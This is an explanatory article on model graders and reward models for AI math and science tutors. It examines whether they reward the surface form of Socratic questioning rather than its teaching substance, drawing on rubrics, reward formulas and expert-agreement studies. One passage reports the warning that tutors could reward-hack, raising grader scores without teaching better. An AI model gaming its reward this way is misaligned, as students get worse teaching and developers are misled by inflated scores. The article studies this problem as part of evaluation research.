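# Model graders that reward the form of Socratic questioning over its substance

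## What separates a useful Socratic question from one that only looks useful

In Socratic tutoring, the tutor doesn't state the answer but asks questions that lead the student to work it out, or to notice a faulty step in their own reasoning. The name comes from Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues questions people until they run into a contradiction among their own beliefs. Teachers today treat the method as a kind of scaffolding, which is temporary support that lets a student do slightly more than they could alone. Hints and simpler sub-problems are also scaffolding. The tutor has to withdraw this support as the student improves, or the student keeps relying on it to get answers.

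Tutors hold back answers because students learn largely from the reasoning they do themselves, but a student who gets too little help flounders. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from a 2007 paper by Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven on this problem of how much help to give. Language models tend to give too much, because much of their training text is questions followed by answers, and later training on human approval favours whatever looks helpful in a single reply. Developers of AI tutors therefore push their models to ask questions, but questions can overload a student who is not ready for them. *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns of this risk in tutors that question by habit.

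Experienced teachers can judge whether a tutor's questions are any good, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer may want scores for thousands of replies a day. The usual substitute is a model grader, a language model that scores the tutor's replies.

### How a model grades a tutor's reply

Model graders come in two types. One is the LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model that receives the problem, the conversation, the tutor's reply and a rubric, meaning written criteria with score levels. It then gives a score or picks the better of two replies. It needs no training for the job. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini this way, and one part of their rubric runs from 0, for a reply with no question, to 3, for a question that calls for reasoning or transfer. The judge in *The Assistance Dilemma* makes only two pass-or-fail decisions, whether everything the tutor stated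 was correct and whether the tutor gave away the solution. In both cases the result depends on the rubric's wording and, where the wording is open to interpretation, on whatever the model learned in training to associate with good teaching.

A reward model learns its standard from examples. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, built one from preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same dialogue with one marked as better. The model reads a dialogue x and a reply y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

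loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m )

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m is an optional margin that requires a wider gap for pairs of very unequal quality. With m at zero, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred reply scores one point above its rival and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Training repeats this over thousands of pairs. The formula contains no criterion for good teaching, so the model can lower its loss using any feature that happens to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. If question marks are more common in the preferred replies, scoring them higher will lower the loss. Developers use the model's scores to rank tutors, and often to train new ones.

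### Five replies to one mistake

Suppose a student adds the top numbers, then the bottom numbers, and writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The correct sum is 5/6. Here are five replies a tutor might give.

| Reply | Wording | Visible markers | What the student still has to reason about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? What does that tell you?" | Two questions | The comparison, and how a sum could come out smaller than one of its parts |
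| B | "What do you think about your answer?" | Question, prompt to reflect | Nothing in particular |
| C | "2/5 is less than 1/2, yet you started with 1/2 and added something to it." | None | How a sum could come out smaller than one of its parts |
| D | "Good effort! Fractions take practice, so keep going." | None | Nothing |
| E | "Shouldn't it be 3/6 + 2/6?" | Question | The sum of 3 and 2 |

Form means the question marks, hedges and invitations to reflect that visibly mark a reply as Socratic. Substance means what the reply gives this student to reason about, judged against the problem and the student's actual error. A and C look nothing alike, but they have nearly the same substance because both present the student with the same awkward fact, though A leaves the comparison to the student and C makes it. B looks much like A but shares almost none of its substance.

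Researchers who study classroom talk count remarks like C as good Socratic practice, even though C asks nothing. In *Regulation of Teacher Elicitations in the Mathematics Classroom*, Nathan and Kim (2009) followed one middle-school teacher through four days of algebra, and their category of "elicitations" includes provocative statements along with questions. C provokes the obvious next thought, that something must be wrong with 2/5.

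B is an empty question because it could follow almost any student answer and doesn't direct the student's attention to anything in particular. E is a giveaway question that states or performs the key step and leaves the student only to agree or do arithmetic. The hard part of this problem is seeing that halves and thirds need a common unit before they can be added. E contains plenty of mathematics, but the tutor has already done the hard part by converting both fractions to sixths. Macina, Kapur and Sachan draw a similar line, since their judge is meant to fail a tutor who makes the remaining work trivial as well as one who states the answer outright.

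E is not always wrong. A student who has tried three times and is close to giving up may need to be shown the step, and Dooley (2009), in *Primary pupils in whole-class mathematical conversation*, accepts that telling is sometimes necessary and even desirable. But a tutor who decides to tell can do so plainly, since phrasing the step as a question, as E does, adds no help.

### Questions that funnel and questions that focus

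Mathematics education had terms for much of this decades before AI tutors. Terry Wood observed mathematics lessons and described two patterns of talk in a 1994 chapter that Dooley summarises. In funnelling, the teacher asks a series of leading questions that guide students to a solution procedure the teacher has already chosen. In focusing, the teacher draws attention to the critical aspect of the problem and leaves the students to resolve it.

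*Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning* (Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle, 2005) gives an example of funnelling from an eighth-grade class. The teacher asks for the slope of the line through (0, 0) and (4, 1), and no one answers. The teacher then asks for the rise, mentioning that the line goes from 0 up to 1, and the students answer "1". The teacher gets the run from them the same way, and within a few lines the class has an equation. Every one of the teacher's turns contains a question, but the students have done little more than subtract zero. As Wood puts it in a passage the paper quotes, "the student needs to know only how to respond to the surface linguistic patterns".

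Their alternative starts from the same silence with the question "What do you think of when I say slope?" One student says the angle of the line, and others recall measuring staircases. When someone proposes a slope of 4, a classmate objects that 4 would be far steeper than the stairs. The two writers made up this dialogue, so it illustrates the distinction but is not evidence that focusing works better.

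A series of questions can also damage students' understanding. Bauersfeld (1980), in *Hidden Dimensions in the So-Called Reality of a Mathematics Classroom*, reanalysed a transcript in which a student correctly explained that two lines were not parallel because they crossed. The teacher wanted an explanation in terms of "slide arrows", a device from an earlier lesson, and kept asking. The students started guessing what he wanted, and one of them drew a circle. In Bauersfeld's reading, the pressure of the questions helped spoil a concept the students already had.

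Reply E is a funnel in a single line. However, Wood's terms fit single replies only loosely, because funnelling and focusing describe what happens over several turns. The tally sheet *Pattern of Questioning Data Collection* (2022) has teachers track their own questioning over several days or a week. Even Reply A could start a funnel if the tutor then ignored the student's answer and pressed on towards sixths, and a grader that scores one reply at a time couldn't detect that.

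Calling questions "Socratic" can also obscure whether they follow the student's reasoning. One task in *MathTutorBench* uses "Socratic questioning" to mean breaking a problem into smaller parts, with at least one guiding question for each step of the correct solution. Such questions can be useful, but they follow the solution's path rather than the student's, as in Wood's funnel.

### Hedges and prompts to reflect

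A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems". A good hedge keeps an idea open long enough for someone to test it. Dooley describes a lesson she taught to nine- and ten-year-olds in Ireland, on adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A pupil she calls Anne proposed thirty times ten, because the numbers from 1 to 5 make 15 and she had doubled that to get 30 for the numbers up to 10. Dooley asked for her reasons, replied that this would "possibly" get the answer, and turned to another child. Two classmates then disagreed, one of whom had found that 1 to 10 makes 55. A little later Anne withdrew the idea herself, explaining that the second five numbers are bigger than the first five. This is a single episode told by the teacher, and Dooley treats her own moves as only one factor in the change of mind. Still, it shows the purpose of the hedge, which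 was to keep a definite claim open for the class to test.

A hedge is empty when it doesn't qualify a specific claim. Removing "might" from "There might be something worth another look here" loses nothing, because the sentence contains nothing about fractions. "It might help to check whether 2/5 is bigger than 1/2" is also hedged, but it gives the student something specific to check. Hedging can also obscure whether the answer was right, which a student who has written 2/5 needs to find out somehow. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested readily affirmed correct answers but often gave vague or non-committal feedback on wrong ones.

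A prompt to reflect invites the student to think again or consider other views, but it may not give them anything specific to examine. "Before you go on, compare the size of your answer with 1/2" gives the student a specific check to make. If the prompt is only "Take a moment to reflect on your approach", a student who thinks fractions are added by adding the numerators and adding the denominators can reflect on that method and see nothing wrong with it.

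A generically worded prompt can still have substance, however. *Computationally Identifying Funneling and Focusing Questions in Classroom Discourse* (Alic, Demszky and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange in which a student reports getting 32 and then 48, and the teacher asks, "And how did you find that?" That question could follow thousands of answers, but most of the expert raters labelled it as focusing. The label is reasonable because the question is about the student's method, and the student replied with part of it. B refers only to "your answer". It might still be useful if the tutor could not tell where an answer had come from, but 2/5 makes it clear enough what this student did.

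### Why credit for questions is not yet a bias

Form carries useful information, so a grader should not ignore it altogether. *MathTutorBench* draws on a set of online tutoring conversations in which expert teachers rewrote novices' replies. The novices tended to correct mistakes by giving the right answer, while the experts more often used Socratic questions and hints, or asked the student to say more about the part that had gone wrong. A grader that could detect only whether a reply contained a question would probably still prefer the expert's reply more often than chance.

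Alic and colleagues had raters with experience of teaching and classroom observation label 2,348 exchanges from fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons as funnelling, focusing or neither, then checked which words correlated with the labels. The word "what" had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings across all the exchanges, but 0.00 among those where the teacher had asked a mathematical follow-up question. For verbs such as "think" and "understand", the correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.03. A few markers kept some value, with "why" at 0.13 and "what else" at 0.11. Most of the vocabulary of inquiry therefore indicates that a teacher asked something but is nearly useless for telling which kind of question it was. A closed question can also be the better kind. Asking one student whether another is correct invites a yes or a no, but the researchers count it as focusing because it directs the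 student to someone else's reasoning.

Form is therefore a real but imperfect sign of quality, and a grader that gives it some credit is acting as a sensible expert would. Form bias is the credit a grader gives to form beyond what qualified experts would give it. For example, neither B nor D gives the student anything to work on, but experts might rate B half a point higher on a five-point scale because it at least gives the student a turn to talk. If a grader rates B two points higher, one and a half of those points are form bias. Measuring this properly takes replies edited so that only the form changes. By the same reasoning, a grader that prefers A to C need not be biased, since A leaves more of the thinking to the student. A preference for B over C would be much harder to justify.

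The definition depends on experts, who don't agree very well. In the same classroom data, one rater's labels correlated with the other raters' at roughly 0.6 when the task included spotting whether there was a relevant question, but at only 0.32 when they only had to tell funnelling from focusing. The raters had already done several rounds of practice, and Alic and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the task, because telling funnelling from focusing is more subjective than judging whether a teacher has asked a follow-up question about the mathematics at all.

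## What graders are told to reward: evidence from their written criteria

Anyone who builds a model grader has to write down what counts as a good reply, either in a judge's rubric or in the rule that picks the better reply in each training pair. Many developers publish these criteria, so readers can check whether a reply could earn credit for asking a question, regardless of its content.

### How MathTutorBench turns criteria into preferences

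The reward model in *MathTutorBench* has unusually full documentation. Macina and colleagues start from a count. For a reply y and a list of n desired criteria,

f(y) = 1(y has criterion 1) + … + 1(y has criterion n)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Two replies to the same dialogue form a preference pair whenever their counts differ, and the reply with the higher count is the preferred one. The difference between the counts, m = f(preferred) − f(rejected), can then serve as the margin in the ranking loss given earlier.

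The pairs come from three sources, and having a criterion means something different in each.

| Source | Pairs | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, a set of school word problems | 22,753 | A sub-question about one step of the solution | The solution step itself |
| MathDial, conversations between human teachers and simulated students | 3,615 | An early teacher turn labelled as probing or focusing | The reference solution |
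| MRBench, tutor replies (mostly by models) with human ratings | 4,521 | The reply that meets more of eight criteria | The reply that meets fewer |

Macina and colleagues also state the rule in words. They mark a reply as preferred if it is a Socratic question or if the teacher's labelled intent is to probe the student's understanding, and as rejected if it contains part of the reference solution or meets fewer of the criteria.

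The word-problem pairs reward form most directly, because the preferred reply is always a question and the rejected one is a solution step. The MathDial pairs match a teacher's turn with a complete worked solution, so a model could tell them apart by question marks, length or conversational tone. Neither source includes pairs in which a good question is preferred to a poor one.

MRBench's eight criteria are that the reply identifies the mistake, locates it, withholds the answer, gives guidance, makes clear what to do next, is coherent, sounds encouraging and sounds human. Identifying the mistake, locating it and giving guidance depend on the student's work. But a reply can meet half the criteria without mentioning any mathematics, by withholding the answer, being coherent, sounding encouraging and sounding human.

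Macina and colleagues trained the published reward model on about 8,100 pairs from MRBench and MathDial. They tried the word-problem pairs in a separate version but left them out of the final one, so those pairs, which draw the crudest contrast between asking and telling, did not affect the benchmark's reported scores.

### Four replies under the rule

The replies to the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 show what this rule can and can't distinguish. The counts in the last column are illustrative, and human raters could easily differ by a point or two.

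| Reply | Question or probing intent? | Part of the solution? | Criteria met, out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? What does that tell you?" | Yes | No | 6 |
| B: "What do you think about your answer?" | Yes | No | 3 |
| C: "2/5 is less than 1/2, yet you started with 1/2 and added something to it." | Not a question, intent arguable | No | 5 |
| E: "Shouldn't it be 3/6 + 2/6?" | Yes | Yes | 5 or 6 |

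The written rule puts A and B in the same category because both are questions and neither contains any of the solution. Someone labelling the teacher's intent might call C focusing, but otherwise nothing in the rule would favour it. E meets one condition for being preferred and one for being rejected, and the rule doesn't set a priority between them.

The count does better with B, which is coherent, sounds human and withholds the answer, but earns nothing for the mistake or for guidance. B ends up three points below A and two below C. With a margin of three, the loss on the pair A and B falls to 0.31 only when the model scores A four points above B. The count handles E less well. E hints that something is wrong and gives the student an obvious next move, and it loses a point only if the rater thinks that writing out 3/6 + 2/6 reveals the answer. Otherwise E ties with A, and because tied replies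 form no pair, the model would learn nothing from this comparison about why A is the better question.

### How well the trained model picks out experts

Macina and colleagues tested the model on 482 pairs from Bridge, a dataset of online tutoring in which expert teachers rewrote novices' replies. The model scored the expert's version higher in 84% of the pairs, against 50% for guessing. They had removed every test item on a topic that appeared in the training data, so familiarity with the topics can't explain the result.

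Three LLM judges (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Prometheus 7B) did the same task and scored below 70%, even with a longer prompt that asked them to look for "nudges, questions, and hints". Two reward models trained on general chat preferences did only slightly better than chance. These results support training graders on examples of teaching, but the three judges are far behind the models available in late 2026, and a judge built on a current model might do much better.

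One result suggests that the 84% doesn't just reflect a preference for questions. The version trained only on word-problem pairs, where the preferred reply is always a question, reached just 60%. Novices ask questions too, so favouring questions helps a grader only a little on this test. The sub-questions also differ in style from live tutoring, which may explain some of the low figure. The examples of novice replies that Macina and colleagues print fit this reading. One reply in the lowest-scoring quarter gives the volume as 70 cubic units and then asks whether the step makes sense. One in the highest-scoring quarter asks whether the value in the tens place is below 5.

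They also trained a separate small classifier for each of several criteria. The one for actionability, meaning whether the reply makes clear what the student should do next, scored 78% on the test set, while those for guidance and for revealing the answer scored 44% and 39%. Combining the classifiers gave no more than 68%. Actionability is sensible to reward, but a question satisfies it more easily than the other criteria, because any question gives the student the task of answering it.

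Another printed example is less reassuring. A committee of 24 people will have two sandwiches each, made with mini croissants that cost $8 a dozen. The student correctly works out that this makes 48 sandwiches, then wrongly assumes that each sandwich needs two croissants and arrives at $64 instead of $32. The reward model gave these scores to four replies:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks how many mini croissants each sandwich requires | 7.66 |
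| Asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| Asks how many sandwiches Margaret needs to make | 4.59 |
| Says she needs 4 dozen at $8, so the cost is 8 × 4 | −1.91 |

Macina and colleagues describe both of the top two questions as aimed at the exact error, but only the first is about the step that went wrong. The second is about multiplying 24 by 2, which the student did correctly. Moving the question from the error to a sound step lowered the score by only 0.19 points, while telling instead of asking lowered it by more than nine. The model doesn't treat all questions alike, since it gave 4.59 to one that merely repeats a step the student has already done. This is one problem with hand-picked replies that differ in several ways, so it can't show how often the model makes this mistake. It does show that a grader can be good at separating asking from telling and still give almost full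 marks to a question about a step the student got right.

The benchmark then uses the grader to compare tutors, reporting how often it scores a tutor's reply above the human teacher's. One OpenAI model won half of these comparisons under a plain prompt and 82% under a prompt that told it to ask guiding and probing questions. Most other tutors' win rates changed much less. The win rate doesn't show whether the OpenAI model taught better with the second prompt or produced more of what the grader credits.

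Macina and colleagues themselves warn that tutors could engage in reward hacking, which means raising the score without teaching any better, and that new models could exploit some unknown pattern in the data. To guard against this, they drew on several sources, most of them annotated by people.

### A reward that looks for surface cues

In HeuristicEdu, form has a term of its own in the reward. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor Chinese primary-school children in science. The reward for a reply is

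R_total = α·R_cog + β·R_eng − γ·R_dir

where α, β and γ are weights. The engagement term, R_eng, is a number from 0 to 1 from a model that detects what Wang and colleagues call surface cues. These include rhetorical questions, analogies, extreme-value language and openings that invite a hypothesis. They chose the cues because, in the logs of a live question-and-answer platform, children were more likely to follow up when a reply contained them. That is a reasonable sign of interest. But a rhetorical question earns the credit whether or not it leads anywhere.

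The depth term uses Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks from 1 (remember) through understand, apply, analyse and evaluate to 6 (create). An LLM judge assigns one level to the student's message and another to the tutor's reply, and the reward is the rise between them:

R_cog = (b_response − b_query) / 5

Suppose the judge puts the student's fraction sum at level 3 because the student is applying a method. Reply A asks for a comparison and an inference from it, which sounds like analysis (level 4) and earns (4 − 3)/5 = 0.2. Reply B asks what the student thinks of the answer, which sounds like evaluation (level 5) and earns 0.4. A real judge might assign other levels, but the formula can't correct this result, because it measures how demanding the request sounds, not whether the reply gives the student a way to meet it.

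The third term penalises giving away the idea that the student is supposed to discover. Each question comes with a list of key terms, such as "photosynthesis" for a question about plant growth, and

R_dir = (key terms the tutor uses that the student has not just used) / (all key terms on the list)

This is the only part of the reward tied to the content of a particular problem, and it can only lower the score. The most successful version of the tutor dropped it by setting γ to zero, so its reward covered only surface cues and Bloom levels, with no term for whether a reply was correct or even on topic.

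The tutor still improved. Wang and colleagues tested each version on 30 held-out questions, with another language model playing the child for up to four rounds. A dialogue counted as successful scaffolding if the simulated child expressed the target concept and the tutor never used any of the key terms.

| Version of the tutor | Successful scaffolding | Dialogues in which the tutor leaked a key term |
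|---|---|---|
| Socratic prompt only | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 797 example dialogues | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Then trained on the full reward | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Then trained on the reward without the directness penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |

These figures count against the simplest version of the worry, that rewarding surface features must produce a tutor with only surface features. In one printed reply, to a child who asks why the sky is blue, the trained tutor asks what colour the sky is at sunset and why that might change. The question opens rhetorically, but it also directs the child to a relevant fact.

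It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reward. Fine-tuning on example dialogues, before the reward was used, accounts for 20 of the 33 points. The remaining 13 points amount to four questions out of 30, and Wang and colleagues put the run-to-run variation at roughly 10 points. A separate nine-trial search over the weights found nothing better than 40.0%. The simulated child is also a capable language model that may already know the concept. If it does, a tutor could succeed largely by withholding the key terms and keeping the conversation going. The model that assigned the Bloom levels during training also judged whether the child had reached the concept. The result is evidence that surface cues can coexist with useful guidance, but only weak evidence that rewarding the cues caused that guidance.

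### What four tutoring benchmarks agree on

These two systems are not unusual in treating questions as a sign of quality. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared the criteria of four sources that developers use to build or evaluate tutors: MathDial, *MathTutorBench*, EduBench and Google's LearnLM. Each has its own vocabulary. What MathDial calls "telling", for example, *MathTutorBench* treats as answer leakage. Underneath, they found five shared criteria for a tutor's reply:

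- It does not reveal the answer.
- It targets the student's particular mistake or state of understanding.
- It asks guiding questions.
- It gives minimal hints instead of full explanations.
- It keeps the discussion on topic and directed towards the goal.

Only the third criterion names a grammatical form. Reply C withholds the answer, targets the mistake, says very little and stays on topic, yet fails because it is a statement. Reply B withholds the answer and is brief. Whether it also passes the third criterion depends on how much weight the grader puts on the word "guiding". A strict grader would fail it because it doesn't guide the student anywhere, while a lenient one would pass it because it is a question. C would do worse on the 0-to-3 questioning scale of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, scoring 0 because it contains no question.

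Neagu and colleagues turned the shared criteria into a five-point rubric that guards against some of these problems. A reply that mostly tells, with a "token question tacked on", gets 2. A question so leading that the answer is obvious gets 3, which is about where E belongs. The top two levels require a question aimed at the student's specific error or current step. That suits A but limits C to a 3, however useful the student finds it. B is harder to place because the judge is instructed to mark down generic content, but the two lowest levels describe replies that give too much away, which B doesn't do. The scale runs from telling to asking well-aimed questions, so a judge has to improvise when a reply does neither.

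Neagu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini apply this rubric to 550 pairs of replies from the training data for the *MathTutorBench* reward model. It scored the preferred reply higher in 516 pairs (93.8%), equal in 32 and lower in two. The two sets of criteria clearly agree, but *MathTutorBench* was one of the rubric's four sources, so this agreement is not independent evidence that either one matches good teaching.

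### Criteria that describe what a reply is for

Some developers define quality by what a reply does for the student, which leaves less room to give credit for wording. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores whole mathematics dialogues on eight dimensions. Its definition of answer leakage includes hints so specific that they "reduce the task to verification", which describes E closely. The definition also allows direct explanation once a student has made enough attempts or is persistently stuck, so a tutor doesn't lose marks for every plain statement. The Socratic guidance dimension covers the quality of the questioning, the effectiveness of the guidance and whether the student remains the main problem solver. A separate dimension credits prompts to explain or verify one's thinking. Both dimensions leave the judge to decide what makes a question good, and a general prompt to reflect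 might satisfy the second.

In *TACT*, a paper on a tutor for learners of English, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further by sorting tutor replies into 13 strategies according to what a reply is meant to accomplish, "not its surface wording". A hint has to give the student a direction, while "try again" only asks for another attempt, so a generic invitation doesn't count as a hint just because it is phrased as a question. The judge sees the strategy labels for the human teacher's original reply and scores whether the tutor's reply fits that strategy and the needs of the dialogue. Wording may still affect the reward through a smaller term that gives credit for cues consistent with the intended strategy. If those cues are particular phrases, a tutor could earn that credit by learning the phrases.

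Criteria that name broad good qualities can have a similar weakness, even if they don't mention questions. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, had a judge read each conversation and give one point for each of five qualities, including "Inspires Active Learning", "Deepens Metacognition" and "Stimulates Curiosity". The judge alone decides whether an empty question stimulates curiosity, and the tutor they trained on this score developed a habit of using formulaic openers.

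Reading criteria can therefore show where an empty question could gain credit and where a useful statement such as C could lose it, but not how large the resulting bias is. The *MathTutorBench* rule favours questions as such, but the model trained under it scored a novice's token question in its lowest quarter, presumably because it learned something from the human ratings that the rule leaves out. Conversely, a judge with a carefully written rubric could still reward empty questions if it ignores the word "guiding" whenever a reply contains a question mark. Measuring form bias requires the grader's actual scores and expert ratings of the same replies.

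## How model grades compare with expert ratings

Researchers usually check a model grader by asking teachers or tutors to score the same replies and then calculating how closely the two sets of scores agree. Agreement ranges from strong to none, and it depends heavily on which quality is scored and how much the replies differ from one another.

### Stronger agreement on warmth than on usefulness

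Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) report one of the better results in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They tested whether a model could extract expert tutors' know-how from transcripts and pass it on to novices, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the resulting replies. To check those scores, they recruited four undergraduates and four PhD students, who had an average of 35 months' experience tutoring mathematics. The test set was 40 replies to mistakes by primary-school pupils. Six tutors rated each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, without knowing how it had been produced.

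The main statistic was Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two graders rank the replies. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The reliability figures measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent the tutors' averaged ratings were for each of two sets of 20 replies.

| Criterion | Rank correlation between GPT-4o and the tutors | Reliability of the tutors' averaged ratings |
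|---|---|---|
| Overall (average of the three) | 0.707 | 0.81 and 0.77 |
| Usefulness | 0.541 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Caring | 0.787 | 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Sounding human | 0.533 | 0.64 and 0.58 |

Usefulness is the criterion closest to substance, because it was defined as leading students to recognise and correct the mistake themselves. The tutors agreed with one another about usefulness at least as well as they did about caring, so noisy human ratings can't explain why GPT-4o matched their ratings less closely on usefulness than on caring. GPT-4o was probably applying a somewhat different standard. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 40 replies. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for usefulness and from 0.6 to 0.9 for caring.

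The overall score averages the three criteria, so close agreement about warmth can make up for weaker agreement about usefulness. This matters for the study's main result, which is that GPT-4o gave novices higher scores when they had read guidance extracted from transcripts rather than guidance that experts had put into words. The difference was 0.82 points for caring but was not statistically significant for usefulness. The extracted guidance told novices to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of their replies opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". Praise is not a marker of Socratic form, but like those markers, it is easy to add without helping the student with the mathematics.

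A small pilot study found a similar contrast in Socratic dialogue. Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, in *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, had GPT-4o write 90 turns of conversation about moving a school's paper registers to an IT system, half with a Socratic tutor and half without. Twelve people answered yes-or-no questions about the dialogues, as did a version of LearnLM, Google's model for education. The statistic was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

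κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa averaged about 0.97 for whether the tutor's tone was encouraging and 0.83 for whether the next step was clear. It was typically about 0.20 for whether the tutor had recognised the student's mistake. A grader that responds mainly to form would produce this pattern. But the dialogues were synthetic, only two of the twelve raters worked in education, and five were unfamiliar with the Socratic method, so the study is little more than a reason to investigate further.

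### Weaker agreement on individual replies

The least favourable figures come from MRBench, the dataset that supplied some of the training pairs for *MathTutorBench*. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset, which contains 1,596 replies to 192 conversations from seven language models and from human tutors. Four trained annotators, all with postgraduate degrees, labelled the replies on the eight criteria described earlier. Where two of them labelled the same conversations, their kappa averaged 0.71. Prometheus 2, an open language model built for grading, then labelled the same replies. The table gives the correlation between its labels and the annotators' labels for three of the nine tutors.

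| Criterion | Expert teachers' replies | GPT-4's replies | Phi-3's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Locates the mistake | −0.25 | 0.01 | −0.58 |
| Withholds the answer | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.51 |
| Gives guidance | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.51 |
| Makes the next step clear | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.46 |
| Is coherent | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| Sounds encouraging | −0.40 | −0.11 | −0.62 |
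| Sounds human | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Maurya and colleagues conclude that the judge's labels are unreliable and suggest that it lacked training on teaching. But lack of training alone would give correlations near zero, not as low as −0.67. The judge's prompt used 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", so a model that usually gives higher numbers to better work may sometimes have reversed the scale. If so, the judge actually agreed with the experts in some of the cases where the correlation is negative.

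The figures near zero may also be due to a lack of variation in the ratings. The annotators found that GPT-4 had identified the mistake in 94% of its replies. Each correlation also covers only one tutor's replies, whereas Cho and colleagues pooled replies from novices, experts and several versions of GPT-4o, so their judge could agree better with the human ratings simply by separating strong sources from weak ones. The MRBench result is therefore poor evidence about model graders in general, especially since Prometheus 2 is an old model.

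A judge can also choose the same overall winner as educators while disagreeing with them about individual cases. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people who reported teaching experience to compare 210 pairs of tutoring excerpts. Five people judged each pair. One excerpt came from a human tutor and the other from MWPTutor, a system that puts fixed rules around GPT-4. The raters didn't know that software was involved. Three LLM judges compared the same pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time.

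The educators and the model judges both preferred MWPTutor's scaffolding, but by very different margins. On a scale from −5 (all five people prefer the human tutor) to +5 (all five prefer MWPTutor), the educators averaged 0.55. GPT-4o chose MWPTutor in 153 pairs and the human in 9, and its answer in the other 48 depended on the order of the pair. The educators' and judges' scores for individual pairs were only weakly correlated. This might be acceptable to a developer who only needs to know which of two tutors is better, but it would be a serious problem for anyone using the judge's verdicts on single conversations to train a tutor.

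Some LLM judges give nearly everything full marks. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems that write lesson activities. Twenty secondary-school mathematics and science teachers scored 30 activities on a four-part rubric, and an LLM judge scored those and 90 more. The judge gave every activity the maximum score for fitting its objectives and for active learning. The teachers' scores differed significantly between the systems only on active learning, a difference the judge missed.

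Wang and colleagues call the judge less discerning than the teachers, but they base this mainly on the teachers' written comments, which praised one system as more creative and closer to ready for classroom use. The teachers could comment on anything, whereas the judge only filled in rubrics. It might have mentioned the same strengths if it had been asked for comments.

### What predicts the ratings that people give

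A researcher needs to know what people reward in the same replies before calling a grader's preference for questions a bias. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) studied this in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, using 2,444 replies to 296 dialogues from a larger dataset that builds on MRBench. They measured quality by adding the annotators' labels for identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. Each label was worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum score of 8.

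They then used software to estimate features of each reply and ran a regression to estimate how quality varied with each feature while the others stayed constant. The regression compared only replies to the same student mistake, so a hard problem or an unusual error couldn't distort the result. They put the features on a common scale to make the coefficients comparable.

| Feature of the reply | Coefficient |
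|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 0.649 |
| Pressing for accuracy (prompting the student to check whether something is right) | 0.586 |
| Restating the student's words | 0.346 |
| Pressing for reasoning (asking the student to explain or justify) | 0.209 |
| Ease of reading | 0.082, not significant |
| Length | 0.066, not significant |
| Politeness | −0.160 |
| Agentic language (words of intention, control and action) | −0.693 |

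All three teaching moves in the table respond to something the student has said or done. The reply "Why are you adding 10mph?" scored high on pressing for reasoning and asks about a specific step, but "Great try! What was your first step?", which scored high on agentic language, could follow almost any attempt. The politeness measure is the closest one here to a count of hedges, because it picks up indirect and softened wording, and its link with quality was slightly negative. The annotators therefore seem to have rewarded certain kinds of question but not tentative phrasing.

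These results have weak points. The software was poor at detecting pressing for accuracy, scoring 0.614 on a test where guessing scores 0.5, even though the test used only the clearest cases. The ratings came from trained annotators who were not necessarily teachers, and their labels could give credit to a bare question. For example, Maurya and colleagues say the reply "24 × 10 = ?" gives no guidance but makes the next step clear. Making the next step clear would by itself earn the reply 2 of the 8 points.

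The finding on length may not hold elsewhere. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues had two experts assess 249 chatbot replies to students learning C++. Longer replies tended to get lower ratings, with correlations of about −0.2, and so did replies with more varied wording. A chatbot's explanation of a programming error can easily run too long, while many human replies in the mathematics data are a single short sentence. Anyone testing a grader for form bias should therefore measure the effect of length in their own data.

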